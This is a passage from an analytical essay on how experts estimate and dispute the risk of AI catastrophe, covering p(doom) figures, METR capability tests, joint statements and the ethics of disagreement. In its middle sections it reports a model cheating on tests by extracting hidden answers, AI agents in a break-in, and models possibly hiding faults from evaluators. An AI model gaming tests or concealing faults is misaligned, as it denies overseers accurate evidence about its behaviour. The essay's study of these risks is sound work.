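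Permanent disempowerment also shows why a common scale of harm is hard to find. People might still be alive and even prosperous, so disempowerment could score zero on a scale that counts deaths. The Delphi panel's scale covered such harms, but only by equating losses of life, money and democracy at rates few people would accept.

Once the parts are filled in, we can tell whether two people disagree. An event that kills everyone also kills a billion people, so Hubinger's probability should be lower than AIRO's for the same period, but it is much higher. Even if all the risk that AIRO's forecasters see before 2050 fell within the next ten years, it would be less than half of Hubinger's minimum, so different definitions cannot explain the disagreement.

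### What a date does to a 10% risk

If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% over ten years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk r satisfies (1 − r)^10 = 0.9, so r is about 1%. The chance of surviving to 2100 comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each decade. Adding 10% per decade would be wrong because humanity can die out only once. Over 7.4 decades, the chance of survival is 0.9^7.4, or about 0.46, so the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 54%.

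Here is the same 10% with four different deadlines, counted from September 2026:

| Claim | Risk per year | Risk over ten years | Risk by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by the end of 2030 | 2.4% | 22% | 84% |
| 10% within ten years | 1.0% | 10% | 54% |
| 10% by the end of 2100 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 10% within a thousand years | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A 10% chance with no date is a much weaker claim than Hubinger's, because it is compatible with every row of the table and with even longer periods.

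Several journalists changed Hubinger's deadline, apparently without noticing. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made it about six years earlier. Shendruk quoted his words correctly but wrote "by 2030" a few lines later, and a summary in the Los Angeles Times has "this decade". Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade that same week, so the journalists may have combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number. Applying the same number to the shorter period more than doubles the yearly risk.

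Few people expect the risk to stay the same every year. The concerned forecasters in Rosenberg's study expect nearly all of it to fall before 2100. Someone who expects the danger to peak when AI first surpasses people can put the risk at 10% for the next decade without putting it at 54% by 2100. When a source gives estimates for two or more dates, as AIRO does, readers don't have to guess one from another.

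### "Without regulation" and other conditions

The chance of a catastrophe also depends on what people do in the meantime. Hubinger gave an estimate without stating any assumption about this. Christiano gave two figures in the same month, 15% in general and about 50% if nobody intervenes, which suggests how much such an assumption can change an estimate.

An overall probability is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 50% if governments do nothing and 5% if they intervene. One thinks governments have an 80% chance of intervening, so her overall figure is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. The other thinks the chance is only 20%, so his is 41%. They disagree only about how likely governments are to intervene, but a newspaper that reported just the overall figures would make him seem nearly three times as worried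 as she is.

A forecast that states its condition may still not show what effect a policy would have. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. Governments might regulate AI mainly after an alarming accident, when it has already proved dangerous. The probability of catastrophe could then be higher in futures with regulation than in futures without it, even if regulation always helps. A minister wants a causal forecast of how regulation would change the risk, but nobody can check that forecast afterwards because only one of the two futures will happen.

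It is not even clear what "doing nothing" about AI risk would mean. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) contrasted AI with climate change. Without climate policy, a company has no reason to care about its own emissions, so scientists can define a future without mitigation. AI companies, however, want to sell systems that do what customers ask, so some safety work is part of making the product. Nobody expects a future with more capable AI and no safety work at all.

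### Tests of capability

Nobody can measure AI risk directly, so people often use measures of something related. The best known is the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

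The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time measures how difficult a task it can do, not how long it can work on its own. Half the attempts at that length still fail, which is why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the graph of this measure does not address reliability. If the odds of success were inversely proportional to task length, the agent would reach 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long. Unlike most office work, the tasks are also self-contained and have answers that a computer can check.

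The measure became much less precise in 2026, because the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks. In May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). One correction to METR's statistical model cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

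When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was treated, and trusted neither figure.

Equal increases on the graph may not be equally hard to achieve either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

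In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap between tests and ordinary work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

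Even a perfect test of capability would leave out what AI systems try to do, who uses them, and how well people can stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between AI's capability and society's capacity to control it, G = C_AI − C_control. They add that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, similarly warns against concluding from AI's successes in mathematics that it can keep improving itself without people.

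Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we learn "almost nothing" from METR's benchmark about whether such scenarios will occur. That is too strong, because a system that can't find its way into a computer network can't bring down a power grid by hacking it. When systems lack such abilities, we have a good reason to call the risk low. Rising scores weaken that reason, even though they don't measure how high the risk has become.

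### Incidents, company thresholds and expert ratings

Incident counts at least measure things that went wrong. The Los Angeles Times wrote of a "sharp rise" in loss-of-control incidents in 2026 but gave no number, and any number would depend on the rules for counting. About 700 agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. Many counts also rely on companies to look for problems and report them. Newsbeast mentions five cases in which people used Anthropic's models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A company that searched less carefully might have reported none.

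More agents will also cause more incidents, even if each agent is as safe as before. Road safety statisticians allow for this by dividing deaths by the distance people drive. To do the same for AI, researchers would need AI companies to tell them how much work agents do in total.

Each AI developer sets its own danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which it promises stronger safeguards. Developers can also revise these thresholds, so two companies that both report being below them may mean different things. Outside testing doesn't necessarily check the thresholds. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before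 METR signed off on it. Even a well-checked threshold is a company's rule about when to act and doesn't provide a probability of harm.

Of these substitutes, only expert ratings, like those of the Delphi panel, cover both probability and harm. But they measure what experts believe, and critics of p(doom) dispute whether those beliefs are any guide to the danger.

### The case against p(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a probability that nobody can justify to the public. They do not oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP survey project. When they reposted their essay on the subject in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that current estimates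 were "no more rigorous" than those of 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to support a probability. The most common is to look at similar events in the past. An insurer can predict a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction from AI has no obvious reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

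A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from these how often a large one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. AI has no accepted theory of this kind. More data would also do less to resolve disagreement about AI than about asteroids, as *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains. People who start with different estimates of asteroid risk move towards agreement as they see more observations, but people with different models of what advanced AI would be can see the same observations and still disagree.

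That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the results show how little basis it has. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower, too close to zero to be visible on the chart.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whose judgment to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it, but G never gives a figure below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred is rare enough to expose this fault, and even then it lowers G's score very little. They calculate that to have a 95% chance of beating G,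 F would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts.

Those numbers are too pessimistic because they are calculated as if F and G forecast different events, which lets luck outweigh the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart. Roughly a thousand would be enough if the organisers asked only about events with a true probability below 1%. That would still be a huge tournament for human forecasters, but it could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor claim is undetectable.

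They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and some scoring rules favor high guesses about rare events. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. The essay deliberately leaves out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, since its authors think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for politics, but leaving those reasons out means the argument can't show that the true risk is lower than the estimates.

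Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a related objection in September 2026. According to Newsbeast, she said that nobody can currently confirm or refute these scenarios scientifically, and that there are too few concrete examples of what a superintelligent AI would do to cause a catastrophe. Waiting won't help much either. If Hubinger's 10% were right, humanity would still have a 90% chance of getting through the decade. Someone who started the decade thinking that his 10% and a risk of zero were equally likely to be right would, if no catastrophe happened, still give his figure a 47% chance at the end. For the same reason, a decade without catastrophe would hardly confirm the claim that the risk is negligible.

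### Why people estimate anyway

Defenders of these estimates reply that anyone who has to decide about AI needs one, and that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and halve the probability, p, of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule would prevent an expected loss of $500 billion × p, so it pays for itself when p is above 2%. A government that rejects the rule because nobody knows p has acted as though p were below 2%. It doesn't need an exact figure, but it has to treat p as either above or below 2%.

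The critics make estimates too. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented that if forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the two can't be confident about the effect of restrictions either. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses. She has also written that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless", but that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

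Numerical estimates can also make disagreements clear when words alone would not. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than the figure they would associate with that label, which would be around 0.015%. Without her number, they might have thought she agreed with them.

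This defence weakens as the harm grows. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, because it prevents all future generations from existing, the break-even value of p falls to almost zero and any guess can justify any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God.

A single number is also a poor guide to what to do. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether customers would want it in mainframes or laptops. Likewise, a government that accepts an estimate of a 10% risk of catastrophe still doesn't know whether to guard power grids, biology laboratories or the AI companies themselves. Grossi (2025) argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of doom. Roughly, people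 don't know what their choices would lead to, and they may not have thought of all the possible situations. The second kind is especially hard to account for because nobody can assign a probability to a scenario they haven't thought of.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat a p(doom) like a road-death rate. That is a reason to publish the assumptions behind an estimate, but it doesn't justify acting as though the estimate were zero.

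### What would make measurement better

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, recommends avoiding vague predictions by tying each one to something objective and giving it a deadline. He is part of the AIRO project, which asks about a scale of losses from AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. If the people who run surveys and forecasting panels agreed on one such scale, with the same dates and a few stated policy conditions, they could compare their results directly. They would need separate questions about lasting loss of human control, because it might not kill anyone.

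Nobody could score a forecast of extinction after the event, but people can observe the steps that might lead to it. In one sequence set out by Sienicki and Sienicki, a dangerous process involving AI has effects in the real world, these spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people are unable to recover. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. The July break-in provides evidence about the first two steps, but little about whether such an attack could spread worldwide or defeat every attempt to stop it.

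Indicators like these can be difficult to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, and said that a model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because it might have learned to hide them. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models are cheating less or hiding it better, and researchers would need to agree in advance on tests to distinguish the two. Secrecy also makes risk harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that an earlier METR study, in November, suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That is an important indicator for anyone worried about runaway improvement, but METR published the study with heavy redactions, so outsiders can't fully check it.

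Forecasts that resolve within months would at least show who predicts AI well, and AI forecasters could make them much cheaper to produce. An AI forecaster won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting contest, in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites an analysis that puts such systems level with superforecasters. They could answer the thousands of questions about rare events that would expose a forecaster like G. But they may be weaker on conditional questions, which policy needs most. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI forecasters did significantly worse on them.

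The questions also have to be worth answering. Metaculus asked whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but defined this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. That definition made the question easy to score, but Narayanan and Kapoor complain that it also made the question of little use for policy.

Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. This works for asteroids because small and large impacts follow the same physics. It would work for AI if a catastrophe were a bigger version of the accidents people can already count. If the catastrophe came instead from a system that behaved well until it could escape control, someone could forecast every small accident correctly and still have no proven skill at forecasting the catastrophe.

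## Joint statements and international assessments

Researchers can agree on a text even when they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Some have signed short public statements, and others have spent months writing long assessments of the evidence. An assessment that also records what its authors dispute is much stronger evidence of a consensus than a list of names, though people cite both as proof.

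### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as professors who study climate change, pandemics and nuclear technology, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Meta's leaders did not sign. LeCun, who led AI research there, had not signed by the day of publication, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

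The signatories agreed that the risk exists and deserves attention, but did not endorse any particular mechanism, probability, date or policy. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sign the same statement as one who puts it at 50%, since even a 0.1% chance means an expected loss of about eight million lives.

In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns, so that each would know that the others were worried and that the others knew it too. A public list of famous names works well for this, and after it appeared in May 2023 nobody could plausibly claim that only people outside the field feared extinction from AI.

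But people soon read more into the sentence. The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* made the same comparison. The signatories had compared how much attention these dangers deserve, not how large they are. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, goes further, writing that a "plurality of leading figures" in American and Chinese AI have signed a statement treating AI as comparable to nuclear war. Nobody counted the leading figures who didn't sign, so the list of signatories can't show a plurality.

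### A prohibition until scientists agree

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a more demanding statement (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

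This time the signatories endorsed a remedy. They still gave no probability, and they did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or which scientists, and how many, would have to agree. They also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell, one of the best-known experts on the list, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban", and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "experts want to ban it".

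The Future of Life Institute has counted 134,015 signatures. Members of the public can sign as well as researchers, so the total is very weak evidence of expert opinion.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,324 signatures by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

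In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs discuss AI that takes over AI research, so that each generation of systems might build the next faster than people could. They see "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They therefore ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of this kind of research. The blogger thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter gives no probability or date, does not mention extinction and does not ask for a slowdown now.

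Even so, CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a demand for slower development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it more accurately as a request for tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". She quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". Some of them evidently want something close to one. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the launch-day list with the comments that 70 people had left, among them these:

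| Signatory | Company | View |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" |
| David Clyde | OpenAI | Afraid of every path he sees without a negotiated slowdown in the near future |
| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Wants binding regulation now |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The present pace is not yet dangerous, but the option to slow down is important |
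| Nate Kratzer | Meta | Good outcomes are most likely, but the risk of catastrophe is worth taking seriously |
| Dawn Song | Meta | Pacing is "heavy-handed and potentially extreme", and people may never need it |
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, but a planned attempt beats a panicked one |

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded that the signatories "don't actually agree with each other". They do agree that the tools the letter requests would be worth having, but disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether anyone should use the tools soon. The other 1,064 signatories left no public comment, so their reasons are unknown.

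The letter's wording allows people with different views to sign it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book behind the If Anyone Builds It website, complained that ordinary readers will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of a test environment, while some signatories mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defends it, because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatories. He is probably right about how to win support for a single request, but more ambiguous wording also makes a signature weaker evidence of what the person believes.

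Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A company that fears falling behind if it slows down alone has a commercial reason to want rules that also bind its rivals, so Miller's question about what else could explain an agreement applies here. The employees who signed may still be sincere. Nearly a quarter of those on the launch-day list (267 people) withheld their names, which suggests they saw some risk in signing even a letter their employers might like.

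More specific statements can also unite competitors. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, together with the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter on the danger of biological weapons made with AI. Axios reporters write in *Behind the Curtain* that almost every AI leader they ask in private names an engineered pathogen as their greatest worry. The leaders agree on a mechanism, deliberate misuse, although Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely. The agreement is also narrow, since only about a quarter of the specialists in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns.

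### What a list of names leaves out

You can't work out from a petition what share of a group supports it. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, tried to do this for "Pacing the Frontier" by dividing the signatures from each company by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
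| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The other 96% may have opposed the letter, agreed with it but feared trouble, or never seen it, so true support could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. The AI Impacts survey has a similar problem with people who didn't respond, but it invited a defined list of researchers and let anyone who saw no danger answer 0%, whereas a petition can't record disagreement. The letter's organisers also seem to have focused on senior people, which would make the list of signatories more impressive but less representative.

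A survey could measure how widely employees agree with a statement if it showed the exact text to a random sample of them and let them reject it anonymously. Without such a survey, signatures are mainly evidence of what the signers think. Whatever their colleagues think, it is significant that chief scientists at rival companies publicly say they may need help to slow down.

People who write a paper together usually commit to more than people who sign a petition, because they endorse an argument as well as a request. In September 2026, 22 people, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research make progress faster and faster. Many other researchers reject that idea. Because co-authors choose one another, the paper is no better than a petition at showing how common a view is. They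 may also disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

### How the climate panel records agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a procedure for including people who disagree, which Bommasani describes as a model for AI. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists selects authors for their expertise while balancing regions, disciplines and institutions. Separate working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways of limiting it.

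Scientists draft the chapters of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report, and outside experts and governments review them in several rounds. For the 2021 report on the physical science, reviewers sent in more than 78,000 comments. The authors meet repeatedly and argue, without voting, until they can either agree or describe what divides them, and a report may set out competing interpretations. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

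The IPCC also uses fixed terms to rate its confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. When it can support a probability, it uses a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Applied to AI risk, these scales would separate the probability of an outcome from confidence in that estimate, which a p(doom) combines in a single number. The finding that criminals use AI for fraud would get high confidence. A 10% chance of extinction would get low confidence, because the evidence is thin and experts disagree, and the IPCC would probably decline to give a number.

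### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the UK's 2023 AI summit. Bengio chairs it. Ninety-six experts worked on the first full edition, published in early 2025. They included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

Like the IPCC, Bengio and his colleagues summarise existing research and leave policy choices to governments. But they publish faster, about once a year, and governments do not approve the text line by line. They also accept sources that have not been peer reviewed, judging them by their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. Important results in the field often appear first in company reports and preprints, so this is hard to avoid, but it makes readers rely more on the experts' judgment. They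 mostly state their findings in ordinary words, without the IPCC's probability scale, so two readers may understand "likely" differently.

The unusually broad list of contributors in 2025 included Hinton and Russell, but also Narayanan and Kapoor, who think estimates of extinction risk are useless for policy, and Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey. They could all contribute because the document doesn't require them to settle their dispute. For example, the experts reported broad agreement that people should assess the "marginal" risk of open models, meaning the danger that openness adds to existing risks, but they disagreed about its size. Bommasani notes that they disagreed most about extreme risks.

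In the 2026 edition, published in February, Bengio and his colleagues treat as established that general-purpose AI has kept improving, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision, and that its abilities remain uneven. They also treat some harms as well documented, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent. They record disagreement about how AI will affect employment and how likely people are to lose control of it.

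The report says that progress in the years to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. This range includes both the future that most worries the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" and one in which what they fear doesn't happen. A narrower range would have misrepresented what experts believed. The report calls the problem this uncertainty creates for governments an "evidence dilemma". The edition predates the July break-in, so it can't show whether the break-in changed anyone's view.

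### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has copied the IPCC more directly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked the panel for one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and scheduled the first for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

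The panel's main weakness is political. Bommasani wrote in 2025 that its function was still unclear and that remarks by President Trump at the UN might have jeopardized its role. The United States later opposed the appointment of the panel's members. Most leading AI companies are American, and they hold much of the best evidence about new models, so without American cooperation the panel may have to rely on what they choose to publish.

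### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani argues that many people produce evidence about AI, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but no established body tries to bring experts closer to agreement. He doesn't want Bengio's team to take this on, because the report already occupies over a hundred people for many months. He also considers the international AI summits too political. In 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, came to discuss "the full spectrum of AI risk", while in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he was there to talk about AI opportunity instead.

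He proposes NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people to its 2024 meeting and has a reputation that governments recognise. He suggests three inexpensive trials:

- A standing group would work on consensus all year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track would invite papers that survey scientists' views or combine conflicting evidence.
- Public debates would take up disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after.

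The surveys are the most useful part, because they could show how many researchers hold a view and whether debate changes it. One session is unlikely to change views much, given how little Rosenberg's participants changed theirs in eight weeks.

Bommasani gives modest examples of suitable topics, such as which tests of AI models are valid enough for regulators to rely on and how a law should decide which models it covers. The Biden administration required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and researchers still dispute whether computing power is a good guide to danger. They could settle either of Bommasani's questions while disagreeing completely about extinction.

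This is also the best part of his answer to the objection that AI researchers are too divided. He argues that people who disagree about which risks matter most can still want better measurement, and can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty before they agree on the answer. He adds that climate scientists also once disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. That comparison is weaker, because AI researchers can't get the kind of observations climate scientists had by holding more meetings.

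He also worries too little about industry influence, which he thinks NeurIPS could manage much as it handles conflicts of interest in paper review. A reviewer with a conflict can be replaced, but if a large part of the field works for AI companies or depends on their money, there may not be enough people without a conflict to take up the question.

### Agreement reached too early

Seeking consensus can distort an assessment even when everyone involved is honest. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that IPCC authors concentrate on expected outcomes because those are easiest to agree on, and so exclude or play down more extreme ones. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out the full effect of faster-flowing ice sheets because the published research gave no basis for an estimate. A reader who looked only at the range could easily have mistaken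 59 centimetres for the worst case. An AI panel that reported only what its members agreed on would similarly exclude or play down loss of control, the risk they disagree about most.

Pressure to agree can also silence dissent, as it did among the geneticists who hid their differences over radiation in 1956. If the field's leading conference announced an official view, a young researcher who disagreed might hesitate to say so. The IPCC's practice of publishing reviewers' objections offers some protection. Bommasani wants debate and uncertainty to be central to his trials, but he also worries that parallel efforts would fragment the result. There is a good case for having several, because by Miller's condition of social diversity, a UN panel and a NeurIPS group that reached the same finding separately would be more convincing than either alone.

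The pressure would be far greater if a law depended on the result, as the superintelligence statement proposes. Finke expects AI companies to work hard to meet any condition for lifting limits on AI, whatever the condition is meant to achieve, while others might try to keep the limits even after AI had become safe. A council of experts could judge whether lifting the limits would raise the chance of extinction over the next 25 years, but governments might weigh the risks differently and reject its answer. Finke considers giving the council narrower technical questions, such as whether developers can prove that a system meets a safety requirement. He recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for what follows, so that governments wouldn't have to define a sufficient consensus before they sign.

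## What to believe when experts disagree

Most people have to form a view of AI risk before any panel of experts agrees on one. They can't check the experts' reasoning, and the experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty. Some philosophers ask what an expert should do when an equally good expert disagrees, while others ask how an outsider can choose between experts.

### Disagreement between equals

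Suppose five friends split a restaurant bill. You calculate in your head that each person owes $43, but one of your friends gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and each of you was right in about half of your past disagreements. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) argues that you should consider the two answers about equally likely. He thinks you should also adjust your view when no simple calculation can settle the matter, as when two weather forecasters with equally good records study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%.

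Philosophers call people with equal evidence and equal competence epistemic peers. On the equal-weight view, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view by considering what would follow if you trusted yourself more. Suppose you and a peer disagree about 100 horse races and never learn the results. If you were 70% confident in your own judgment each time, you would expect to have been right about 70 races and your peer about 30. You would conclude that you are the better judge, although you have learned only that the two of you disagree. Elga considers this absurd, so he thinks you can't favor your own judgment in any single race either.

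Christensen uses a case about two doctors with the same patient to challenge the idea that people can reasonably hold different views and leave it at that. One doctor puts the probability of diagnosis A at 65% because it is simpler, and the other puts it at 35% because diagnosis B fits the data slightly better. The treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. The first doctor can hardly say that her colleague's view has as much support as hers and then prescribe the treatment anyway. Either she thinks he has weighed the evidence badly, or she should move towards his view. AI experts face a similar choice, since the sceptics in Rosenberg's study gave more weight to the historical record and the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments.

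The main difficulty is that nearly everyone has intelligent, well-informed friends who disagree with them about politics, ethics and philosophy. Giving those friends' views equal weight would seem to leave you with no convictions on these subjects, which Elga calls the problem of spinelessness. He answers that such friends are rarely peers in his sense. A peer is someone you think would be as likely as you to be right if you disagreed, setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question. This is easy to judge for a multiplication problem. But if Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, they also disagree about whether people have souls and how important rights are, so Ann expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, however clever Beth is.

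Elga's answer lets you keep your convictions, but you end up deferring mostly to people who already share most of your views. The equal-weight view therefore helps least in the disputes where people most want help. He replies that you should still listen to opponents' arguments with an open mind, and that the question is only how much their disagreement itself should change your mind.

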